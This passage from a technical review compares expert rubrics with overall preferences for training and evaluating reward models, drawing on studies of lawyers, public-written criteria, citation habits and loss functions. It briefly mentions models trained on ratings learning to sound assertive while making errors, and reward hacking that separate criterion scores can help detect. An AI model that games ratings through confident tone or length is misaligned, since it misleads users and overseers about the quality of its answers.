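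Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55% of the time, although they usually saw different answers. They would agree about as often if each independently had a 67% chance of favouring the higher level. The correlation of 0.908 therefore doesn't show that a typical lawyer could order the answers reliably.

Pooled rubric scores were right in 57% of cases, below the 64% that the voting calculation predicts. With only 30 tasks, the gap may be chance, but Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Averaging removes errors that differ from one annotator to the next. If the rubric leaves out whatever makes one answer better, all the annotators make the same error, and adding annotators won't correct it.

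### Where the legal rubrics fell short

To find the problem, the researchers compared how answers at different levels scored on individual criteria that award points. Both answers received the same number of points about three quarters of the time. Excellent answers received more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. On a rubric with 12 such criteria, an excellent answer would on average score higher than an intermediate one on 1.7 criteria and lower on 1.3. Which answer gets the higher total then depends on a very small difference, which one strict or careless mark can reverse.

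Total scores varied widely, so the ties did not come from every answer getting full marks. Penalties also explain little of the lawyers' results, since removing them raised the share of cases in which pooled scores gave the intended order from 57% to about 60%.

More likely, the rubrics and the instructions to Claude emphasised different things. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and matched 67 of them to the six qualities, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. For example, a criterion might require a memo to identify the clause that a change of ownership would trigger. A memo that names the clause in one line earns the same point as one that also explains what the client should do about it. The second memo is better, but the rubric would need another criterion to credit the explanation. The lawyers' rubric scores are therefore evidence only about these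 30 rubrics, and a rubric with more criteria for depth or judgement might do better.

The intended order is also an imperfect standard. It reflects what the researchers asked Claude to write, and some "excellent" answers may be no better than their "good" counterparts. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice preferred the higher level only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may have valued something other than the six qualities. Their rubric scores matched the intended order 50.6% of the time, only slightly less often than their preferences did.

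LLM judges showed the same pattern more strongly. All eight judges tested recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by applying the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was right in 89.0% of comparisons but only 46.5% of the time with rubric scores. For GPT-5.4, penalties were a large part of the problem. It gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Better answers were also longer, which gives a judge more places to find fault.

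Comparisons may also be easier to make consistently, whatever the rubric contains. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts rated paintings one at a time and compared them in pairs on several qualities. They agreed more when comparing on nearly every quality. The advantage was largest for overall quality and conception, which are hard to define, and smallest for colour. This fits an old finding in psychology that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can place one of them on a scale. However, agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because the same irrelevant feature can impress everyone.

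### How much of the preference was for length?

In *JudgmentBench*, length is the obvious candidate for such a feature. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and always choosing the longer answer in a pair would have picked the one at the higher level 99.3% of the time. The lawyers evidently didn't do this, since they chose the higher-level answer only 66.9% of the time, but length could still have influenced them.

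To find out, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the length difference reversed. The researchers kept the excellent answer and had Claude write a new, longer version of the intermediate one. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the intermediate one 700, the target length for the new version was 2,100 words. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but they preferred it in only 43.7% after the reversal.

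The researchers estimated the effect of length with a simple model. Let L be the advantage an answer gets from being the longer one, and Q the excellent answer's remaining advantage. Then

share preferring the excellent answer before = 50% + Q + L

share preferring the excellent answer after = 50% + Q − L.

Half the difference between the two shares gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length thus accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3 points above chance. With only 12 lawyers, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

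The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the weaker answer changed. The second assumption is doubtful because a language model asked for three times as many words will probably add some useful analysis, which may have made the new "intermediate" answer better than the old one. Part of the 66% associated with length may therefore reflect what the extra words contained.

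Even so, the result narrows the lead preferences had over rubrics. Under the model, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if both answers were the same length, slightly above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The comparison is rough because the 300 pairs were not a random sample and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Longer answers can also score better on a rubric because they have room to meet more criteria.

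Other experiments suggest that people like longer answers mainly when the extra length is useful. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowd workers' overall ratings rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested padding more directly by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as wordiness, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers. Across five such features, the exaggerated feature correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12), but positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36). In the lawyers' case, the longer answers were new drafts rather than padded copies, which may be why so many lawyers preferred them.

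### Criteria written by the public

The legal rubrics came from experts who took no part in the comparisons. In *CoVal*, a study at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) instead collected criteria from members of the public, then tested whether those criteria predict what the public prefers.

About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 invented prompts on topics where people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four answers that a model had written from different points of view. They then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own criteria. After a language model helped remove unclear or irrelevant entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

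The full rubric for a prompt keeps all of its usable criteria, 15.4 on average, including ones that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but also to explain the Islamic context. No answer can fully satisfy both. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable sum. The weight of each criterion is

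weight = (mean rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. If 16 people give a suggested criterion a mean rating of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so a rating of 10 gives it a weight of 10 × 1 = 10. One enthusiastic participant can count for almost as much as 16 moderately favourable ones. Hitzig and colleagues describe the formula as a prototype and have published the individual ratings so that others can try alternatives.

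The core rubric is much shorter. A language model, with some human review, rewrites the criteria so that all are positive, merges those that repeat each other, and keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it meets. This process removes the contradictions but favours the dominant views among the participants. For the question about Senegal, the core rubric includes a neutral tone, advantages backed by sources, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but no longer includes the Islamic context.

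### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

To test the rubrics, the researchers took the crowd's highest-ranked answer to each of 140 prompts and had a model revise it in two ways, once to meet more of the criteria and once only to make it more helpful and clear. Then 982 people, 685 from the first study and 297 new, ranked the three versions.

Participants preferred the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. This held for both rubrics and for both new and returning participants. Hitzig and colleagues also averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt into a single crowd ranking. The full rubric matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs, and the core rubric on 76%.

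The gap between 60% and 75% arises because people disagree with each other. For example, in the released data from the first study, 14 people ranked four answers to a question about whether everyone should stop eating beef. One answer weighed the arguments on both sides, another stressed personal freedom, and a third said people should definitely stop. Seven people ranked the balanced answer above the one about freedom, six ranked them the other way round, and one called it a tie. A rubric that puts the balanced answer first matches the group's overall order on this pair, but it predicts the choices of only seven of the 13 people who had a preference. The same rubric would predict nearly everyone's choice between the balanced answer and the one telling people to stop, because 13 of the 14 preferred the balanced answer.

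A short calculation shows how much disagreement would explain the results. Suppose that on every pair, a share m of people side with the majority, and that the rubric matches the majority on 75% of pairs. The rubric is then right about an individual choice with probability

0.75 × m + 0.25 × (1 − m) = 0.25 + 0.5m.

For this to equal 61%, m must be 72%. Two randomly chosen people would then agree with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%. By this estimate, the rubric predicts a person's choice about as well as another participant's choice would. A rubric that always matched the majority would still predict only 72% of individual choices.

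In practice the majority is larger on some pairs than on others, and most of the rubric's mistakes are probably on pairs where opinion is nearly even. If so, agreement between participants was lower still, perhaps about 55%. Relatedly, Hitzig and colleagues found that rubric scores predicted choices only slightly better than chance when two answers had similar scores, and much better when the scores were far apart.

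The 75% figure may be inflated because one of the three answers was revised to meet the criteria, so the test partly measured whether people like answers that contain what earlier participants had asked for. Adding those points may also have made the answers longer. On the four original answers, which expressed different points of view, the full rubric matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs and the core rubric on 58%. This is surprisingly low, since the participants wrote their criteria after reading those answers. The researchers caution against comparing the two results directly because the answers differed. Still, the lower figures may better indicate how well such rubrics settle a real conflict of values, since the 75% came from comparing three versions of one popular answer.

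The core rubric did about as well as the full one on the new answers, and the two ranked about 90% of pairs the same way. Four criteria that people care about seem to provide most of the information that 15 do, which suggests that length was not the problem with the legal rubrics. *CoVal*'s participants wrote down what they wanted from an answer to a specific request, and the researchers then asked people to choose by much the same standard. But *CoVal* measures success by popularity, and a criterion that many people like can still be wrong. Hitzig and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of quality.

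Expert rubrics can also help predict preferences when they cover what experts look for. In *ResearchQA* (2025), a test of scientific question answering, researchers with doctoral-level training checked answers against rubrics and chose which answers they preferred. LLM judges came closer to the experts' choices when given the rubrics.

### Errors behind confident wording

Annotators' overall preferences are an especially poor guide to factual accuracy when annotators don't check the facts. Hosking and colleagues studied this by having one group of crowd workers rate answers overall from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they thought important, while a second group marked whether each of ten kinds of error was present. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions.

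The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's own text had a much smaller effect. False claims are harder to notice than refusals, especially in fluent writing, so their small effect may mean either that people didn't mind them or that they didn't notice them.

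A second experiment suggests that they often didn't notice. The researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowd workers saw only the answers. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves, as a stand-in for experts. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
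|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported about half as many factual errors in assertive answers as in ordinary ones, although the researchers found no fewer. The researchers' figures seem to rest on only about 60 answers per style, so the rise from 20.3% for ordinary answers to 24.6% for assertive ones amounts to about two answers and may be chance. Cautious answers had a lower error rate because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The gap between the workers' and researchers' error rates stands out, growing from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones.

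These crowd workers were applying a criterion, "is the response factually incorrect", rather than giving overall preferences, and they had been instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Annotators who are given a criterion know what to look for, but they may still lack the knowledge to find it or a reason to spend ten minutes looking. A criterion that states the correct fact, such as a drug's maximum dose, avoids much of this difficulty.

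Using separate criteria also didn't make the judgements fully independent. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though relevance doesn't affect whether a statement is true. This resembles the halo effect suspected in *HelpSteer*. Comparisons may have the same weakness. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared AI-written literature reviews separately on outline, content and references. Their preference on content matched their preference on outline in 69.4% of cases, but matched their preference on references in only 55.6%. The paper suggests that headings and section titles swayed judgements of content, though a system that plans well may also write better content.

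Asking annotators about criteria first can change their overall judgement. The crowd workers who looked for errors then gave an overall rating, while another group gave only a rating. Ratings from the workers who had looked for errors were more closely related to almost every kind of error. A developer who wants annotators to take accuracy seriously could therefore ask about criteria first, but the overall ratings would no longer be an independent check on those criteria.

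Answers that people found more assertive also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, so a model trained to earn high ratings could learn to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same level of rated quality, people found Llama 2 more assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the two models also differed in size, developer and training data. The comparison does show that answers can receive similar ratings without being equally assertive.

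### What experts reward in citations

Experts' overall preferences can be just as hard to interpret as crowd workers', even though experts know more. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined how citations relate to experts' choices between answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 pairs of answers from SciArena, for which 102 researchers compared answers from 23 models, and 169 pairs from *ResearchQA*. In both cases, the experts could open the cited sources.

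The study counted each answer's citations and used entropy to measure how evenly they were spread across sources. Entropy is highest when every citation is to a different paper. Five citations to five papers have an entropy of 2.32, but if four of the five are to the same paper, the entropy is 0.72. The study then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature was related to an answer's chance of winning, holding the other features constant, including length and how much of the content was unique to that answer. The table gives the change in that chance when an answer's lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

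| Feature | SciArena | *ResearchQA* |
|---|---|---|
| Greater variety of sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |
| Longer answer | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

Experts in both data sets favoured answers with more varied sources but fewer citations in total. They may have liked broad evidence and disliked clutter, but they did not record their reasons. The features also do not show whether a cited paper supports the sentence it follows. The results are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the preferences. The results for length differed between the data sets, so it is not safe to assume that people always favour longer answers. Hou and colleagues attribute this to differences in the annotators, the answers or the way the data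 sets were built.

Members of the public seem to treat citations differently. *Search Arena* (2025) found that ordinary users comparing answers from models with web search tended to prefer those with more citations. The two studies used different questions and statistical controls, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. The users' preference for citations resembles that of the crowd workers at Anthropic who favoured answers with links that didn't work.

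The four LLM judges that Hou and colleagues tested also favoured varied citations, but unlike the experts, they did not clearly penalise mismatches between the text and the reference list. All four became less likely to choose an answer when the researchers scrambled the words in its cited titles or changed the years. Attaching the wrong web address to each title had a much smaller effect. The judges had no access to the sources, so they had little chance of noticing that a link led to the wrong paper.

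Hou and colleagues point out that developers often let experts decide what makes an answer good, assuming that a reward model will learn their standards from their choices. If the experts skim the references, the model learns from that too. Hou and colleagues recommend giving annotators explicit criteria for citations and tools that show the relevant passage of each source.

### What each judgement measures

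The choice of method depends partly on what a developer wants to know. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Kishore and colleagues (2026) checked an automatic evaluation against preferences between AI-written scientific reports. They concluded that preferences are best suited to ranking whole systems. They needed experts to judge a particular quality explicitly to find out whether an evaluation measures it correctly, and even then subjectivity remained a problem.

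A rubric total measures only the properties its writers included, with the weights they chose, and only as far as annotators can detect those properties. An overall preference can also reflect persuasiveness or good judgement that no criterion mentions, as well as length and a confident tone. For example, a lawyer may prefer the more persuasive of two memos even though it omits a filing deadline, while a rubric that includes the deadline gives the other memo a higher score. Both judgements can be accurate because they measure different things.

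## How can a reward model learn from both scores and preferences?

A developer who has both criterion scores and overall preferences still needs a single reward for each answer. The two kinds of judgement require different training methods, because a score rates one answer while a preference compares two. A reward model can learn from either kind alone, from one after the other, or from both together.

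### Learning from a score and learning from a choice

Developers train on scores by regression. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and predicts a number for each criterion. Training then reduces the squared error,

loss = (predicted score − annotators' score)²,

averaged over the criteria. In the headache example, the annotator gave Response 1 a 4 for correctness. Predicting 3 costs 1, and predicting 2 costs 4, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

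For preferences, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotators' choice,

loss = −log sigmoid(a − b),

where a is the score of the chosen answer and b that of the rejected one. The loss is close to 0 when the chosen answer scores far higher and 0.69 when the scores are equal, and it keeps growing as the rejected answer pulls ahead.

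Regression gives a reward model's scores a fixed meaning. A model trained on helpfulness scores mostly predicts values between 0 and 4, and a 4 means "perfectly helpful" whatever the prompt. Pairwise training fixes only the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues' best pairwise model gave the answers in one benchmark rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A developer filtering training examples can therefore set a minimum score with a regression model, but can use a pairwise model only to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

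### Do the scores already contain the preferences?

Until 2024, no suitable public data set had both scores and preferences for the same answers, so comparisons of the two methods used different data for each. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has both, and its final preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the answers' helpfulness scores. The correlation is no doubt high partly because the same people gave both judgements in one sitting and the team removed outlying labels.

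When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale. But annotators could not call two answers equal, so random choices could account for much of the 45.5%. If three annotators each choose "slightly better" for one answer or the other at random, all three agree 25% of the time, and the data set records a preference. With five annotators, at least three always agree, and the filter keeps those three.

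An older experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found far more conflict between the formats. Annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices by checking which answer in each pair was rated higher. The table shows the result for 500 comparisons.

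| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both formats give the same verdict | 40.6% |
| Ratings are tied, but the comparison favours one answer | 27.5% |
| Ratings favour one answer, but the comparison is a tie | 17.5% |
| The formats favour different answers | 14.2% |

Most of the reported disagreement of about 60% comes from cases where one format gives a tie and the other a choice. The figure also needs a baseline, because people disagree even when they use the same format. In the same study, a fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a choice as half a match. By that rule, ratings and comparisons match 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%, of the time. The two formats seem to disagree about as much as people using the same format do, so ordinary inconsistency could explain most of the result.

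Some of the conflict did come from the format. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers marked the denser one down for straying from the instructions.

An evaluation's format can also affect which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The first difference is substantial, but the second is too small to show that training on ratings was better.

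### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary pairwise loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Wang and colleagues compared it with two losses that use the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

regular = −log sigmoid(a − b)

margin = −log sigmoid(a − b − m)

scaled = −m × log sigmoid(a − b).

Suppose annotators called the chosen answer much better than the rejected one, so m = 3, and the model scores it 1 point higher. The regular loss is −log sigmoid(1), or 0.31. The margin loss is −log sigmoid(1 − 3), or 2.13. The scaled loss is three times the regular one, or 0.94.

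With the regular loss, the model only has to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. With the margin loss, the gap between the two scores has to exceed 3 before the model counts as more likely right than wrong. The scaled loss counts one strong preference as three slight ones, without setting a target for the gap, so strong preferences take priority when the model can't fit every pair.

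Training depends on the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. The table gives the slopes for a pair with m = 3.

| Loss | Model has it badly wrong (gap −3) | Model is right by a little (gap 1) | Model is right by a lot (gap 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

Despite their different losses, margin and scaled training push about equally hard at a gap of 1. At the extremes, the scaled loss concentrates on pairs the model gets badly wrong, while the margin loss keeps pushing on pairs the model already gets right. All three losses always push the gap in the right direction, so Wang and colleagues seem mistaken in suggesting that a high margin loss on a correct prediction could drive the model away from it. They argue more convincingly that scaling helps because annotators make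 more mistakes on close pairs, which the scaled loss weights least.

### Training on one format, then the other

The team trained Llama 3.1 70B with each method and tested the results on RewardBench. The table gives overall scores.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five criteria | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regular pairs | 91.5 |
| Margin pairs | 91.5 |
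| Scaled pairs | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then regular pairs | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin pairs | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled pairs | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled pairs made from the scores | 92.9 |
| Scaled pairs, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 |

Neither format clearly beat the other. Helpfulness regression and scaled pairs differed by 0.3 points, or about nine of the benchmark's 2,985 tasks if all tasks count equally. Using preference strength made a bigger difference, since scaled pairs scored 1.2 points higher than regular ones.

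The best results came from training on the two formats in turn. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because the second stage brought no improvement when the team replaced the annotators' preferences with pairs made by comparing helpfulness scores. The stated preferences must therefore have held some information that the scores lacked, and this experiment is better evidence of that than the 45.5% figure. The gain is small, though, at 0.8 points between single training runs.

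The order of training also mattered. A model trained first with regression begins pairwise training with sensible scores between 0 and 4, whereas one trained first on pairs may begin regression by scoring an answer at −20 when the target is 3. Such large initial errors probably undo some of what the model has learned.

Extrapolation moves the model's weights further in the direction that pairwise training moved them. The team tried nearly 30 step sizes before choosing one. It also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. Differences of a few tenths of a point between methods may therefore come as much from this selection as from the methods themselves.

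The researchers also used this setup to test their filtering directly. When they put back the pairs on which even the closest three labels were more than two points apart, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the labels instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. This is stronger evidence for filtering than the earlier comparison of *HelpSteer2* with other data sets, because here the prompts and answers came from the same collection. However, the benchmark has one better answer per pair, so it doesn't test matters of taste.

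Training on annotators' written reasons did not help. A model that learned to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one that learned only to name the better answer. The team had only about 6,600 training pairs with free-form reasons, so more structured comments or a larger set could give a different result.

### Why did five criteria do no better than one?

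As with *HelpSteer2*, the team chose the weights for the five scores by their results on a benchmark, here RewardBench itself. It tried values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, including one that gives helpfulness all the weight. Poor weighting therefore can't explain why the five-criterion model scored lower (92.4) than the helpfulness model (93.0). Either learning all five scores at once made the helpfulness predictions slightly worse, or the difference is due to chance.

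The extra criteria could add little in any case. In *HelpSteer2*, correctness scores nearly duplicated helpfulness scores, and coherence scores hardly varied. Complexity and verbosity were almost unrelated to helpfulness, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.06, so they could hardly help to pick the better answer overall. The data set's developers had argued that a separate verbosity score would stop a reward model from mistaking length for quality, but the annotators who scored these answers had barely favoured long ones, so there was little bias to prevent. Criteria that measure something the overall score misses, such as whether an answer gives the right dose, might help more.

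Separate scores are still useful for inspecting training. If a language model's rewards rise while its predicted correctness stays flat and its verbosity climbs, the developer has an early sign of reward hacking. This works only if each score responds to the criterion it is named after. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* on a reward model that gives five scores, each from 1 to 5. They took 200 good answers and made five altered versions of each, with each version worse mainly on one criterion.

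The matching output fell the most every time, but it fell by 0.93 points for clarity and only 0.15 for accuracy. Damaging clarity also lowered the output for following instructions by nearly as much, 0.86 points. The accuracy output was lower for the less accurate version in 88% of cases, so a developer could use it to compare two versions of an answer. However, a fall of 0.15 would be easy to miss when looking at one answer alone.

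### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights give each criterion the same importance for every request. In the headache record, Response 1 scored 4 for correctness and 3 for clarity, and Response 2 scored 3 and 4. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for clarity, Response 1 wins by 3.7 to 3.3. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Giving clarity more weight would be a mistake for a question about drugs, but could be right for a request to make a paragraph easier to read.

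*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that learns how to weight criteria. The model first learns by regression to predict 19 criterion scores drawn from eight data sets. The researchers then freeze this part of the model and train a small network, called a gating layer, that takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The gating layer learns from preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss, how much each criterion should count for a given kind of prompt.

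Most of the 19 outputs rose with verbosity, and a model that can't use negative weights has no way to subtract it. The researchers therefore corrected every output in advance:

corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score.

They chose λ separately for each criterion so that, across the UltraFeedback answers, the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity. This removes the correlation only on average, so longer answers could still score too high on some kinds of prompt. The correction may also unfairly lower the scores of answers that are longer because they are more complete.

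ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6. (These totals include an optional category that the NVIDIA results above leave out.) The largest gains were on difficult chat, from 65.1 to 76.8, and reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. ArmoRM also had additional training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the learned weights.

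Other developers have adapted the design. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) replaces the single predicted score for each criterion with a range of likely scores, and the gating layer combines these ranges. *Mecellem Models* (2026) weights five qualities of Turkish legal writing according to the prompt, so priorities can vary with the area of law.

A model can also learn from scores and preferences at the same time. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a pairwise output and several criterion outputs to the same language model and trained them together by adding the two losses. The scored answers need not be the same as those with preferences, which is convenient because preferences are easier to collect.

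In one test, Zhang and colleagues used 40,000 preference pairs and the roughly 20,000 scored answers in HelpSteer2. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the scores reached 52.0% on RM-Bench, barely above chance. After joint training on scores and preferences, the average of the model's criterion outputs reached 64.4%. Joint training also improved the pairwise output, raising its RewardBench score from 64.2 to 71.0 in a smaller model. They attribute the gains to the two kinds of training complementing each other. But the joint model also saw more data than either of the models it replaced, which may account for part of the improvement.

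### Why RewardBench no longer separates strong models

By 2025, RewardBench had become a poor test of the best reward models. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead for *HelpSteer3-Preference* because the top models already scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room for improvement. Their other reason was that RewardBench contained accidental clues to which answers were correct. In the mathematics tasks, for example, correct answers put the final result in a box, while wrong ones put it under a heading.

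GPT-4 chose the better answer for some of the difficult chat tasks, which favours reward models trained on its judgements. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* study compared NVIDIA's best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data appears to have included GPT-4 judgements. NVIDIA's model trailed by 1 to 2 points on chat tasks that people had labelled, but by 11 to 19 points on those that GPT-4 had labelled.

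A high RewardBench score also did not guarantee a useful reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used for training. The NVIDIA model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored only 70.7% on RM-Bench overall and 48.0% on RM-Bench's hard part, which is slightly below chance.

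*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models than the original *RewardBench* (2024). Most of its prompts are new ones from real users, and on most tasks the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Guessing scores 25% on those tasks, compared with 50% on the original. Models score about 20 points lower on the new test.

The new scores predict well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several finished answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. They predict results in reinforcement learning less well. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models there, and some with high scores did badly because their developers had built them from a different starting model than the one being trained.

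### Multi-criterion models on newer tests

ArmoRM lost its lead on the harder benchmarks. The table combines results from *Multi-Head ProbeRM* and *Skill-RM* (2026), which presents a system that judges answers using written criteria.

| Reward model | How it judges | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 19 criteria, weights set by the prompt | 65.4 | 67.6 | 53.4 |
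| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | One score, learned from pairs | 71.5 | 70.0 | 60.8 |
| ProbeRM, 8B | Five criteria, equal weights | 69.5 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | One score, learned from pairs | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM, 27B | Written criteria | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The single-score Skywork-Reward-V2 is far ahead of the other 8B models and about level with Skill-RM, which uses a language model more than three times as large. This shows that a reward model doesn't need separate criteria to do well on these tests, but the systems differ in training data and starting models, so the table can't show which method is best. Two 27B models from the same family allow a closer comparison. The one with ranges of likely scores reached 76.7 on RewardBench 2, and the single-score Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reached 75.8.

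Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test in the ProbeRM study. They first trained a model on about 95,000 preference pairs and froze it. Two stronger language models then scored 18,800 answers on accuracy, instruction-following, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. The researchers trained either five outputs, one for each criterion, or a single output that predicted the average of the five scores. The table gives the mean result on the three newer benchmarks and a set of school teachers' preferences.

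| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| Pairs, then one output for the average score | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| Pairs, then five outputs, averaged | 66.0% | 68.1% |

The model with a single output achieved most of the improvement over pairs alone, so adding the scores seems to have mattered much more than splitting them into separate outputs. The scores came from stronger language models rather than people, so part of the gain may reflect what those models know.

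The small effect of splitting is expected, because if the five outputs were plain weighted sums of the same frozen features, fitted by squared error, their average would be identical to one output fitted to the average score. ProbeRM is close to this case, but it keeps each output between 1 and 5, uses a slightly different error measure and decides separately when to stop training each output. Separate criteria can improve a ranking more when the weights vary with the prompt, as in ArmoRM, or when learning the criteria also changes the underlying model, as in joint training.

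Another design makes the criterion part of the input, so the model isn't limited to a fixed list of criteria. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at NVIDIA that reads a prompt, an answer and a criterion such as "code readability", then predicts whether the answer meets the criterion. To create the training data, a language model turned annotators' written comments into yes-or-no judgements. The paper reports that such models can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. They scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench.

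Both benchmarks mostly test correctness, so the team also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which one answer meets a stated criterion and the other doesn't. The criteria include avoiding repetition and leaving out irrelevant information, and three annotators had to agree on each verdict. A less repetitive answer can still be worse overall. A reward model that prefers such an answer would be marked wrong on a benchmark of overall quality, but right on PrincipleBench if the criterion is avoiding repetition.

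## What happens when a rule and a preference conflict?

Criterion scores and preferences are easy to combine when they favour the same answer. The choice of method matters most when annotators prefer an answer that breaks an expert's rule. Suppose a pharmacist requires every answer to the headache question to state the daily limit for both drugs. Answer B gives both limits but reads like a leaflet. Answer A is friendlier, and Answer C is warmer and more reassuring than either, but neither A nor C mentions the limits. A preference reward model scores A at 2.0, B at 1.2 and C at 3.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, C's lead of 2.3 means an annotator would choose C over B about 91% of the time.

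### Four ways to combine the scores

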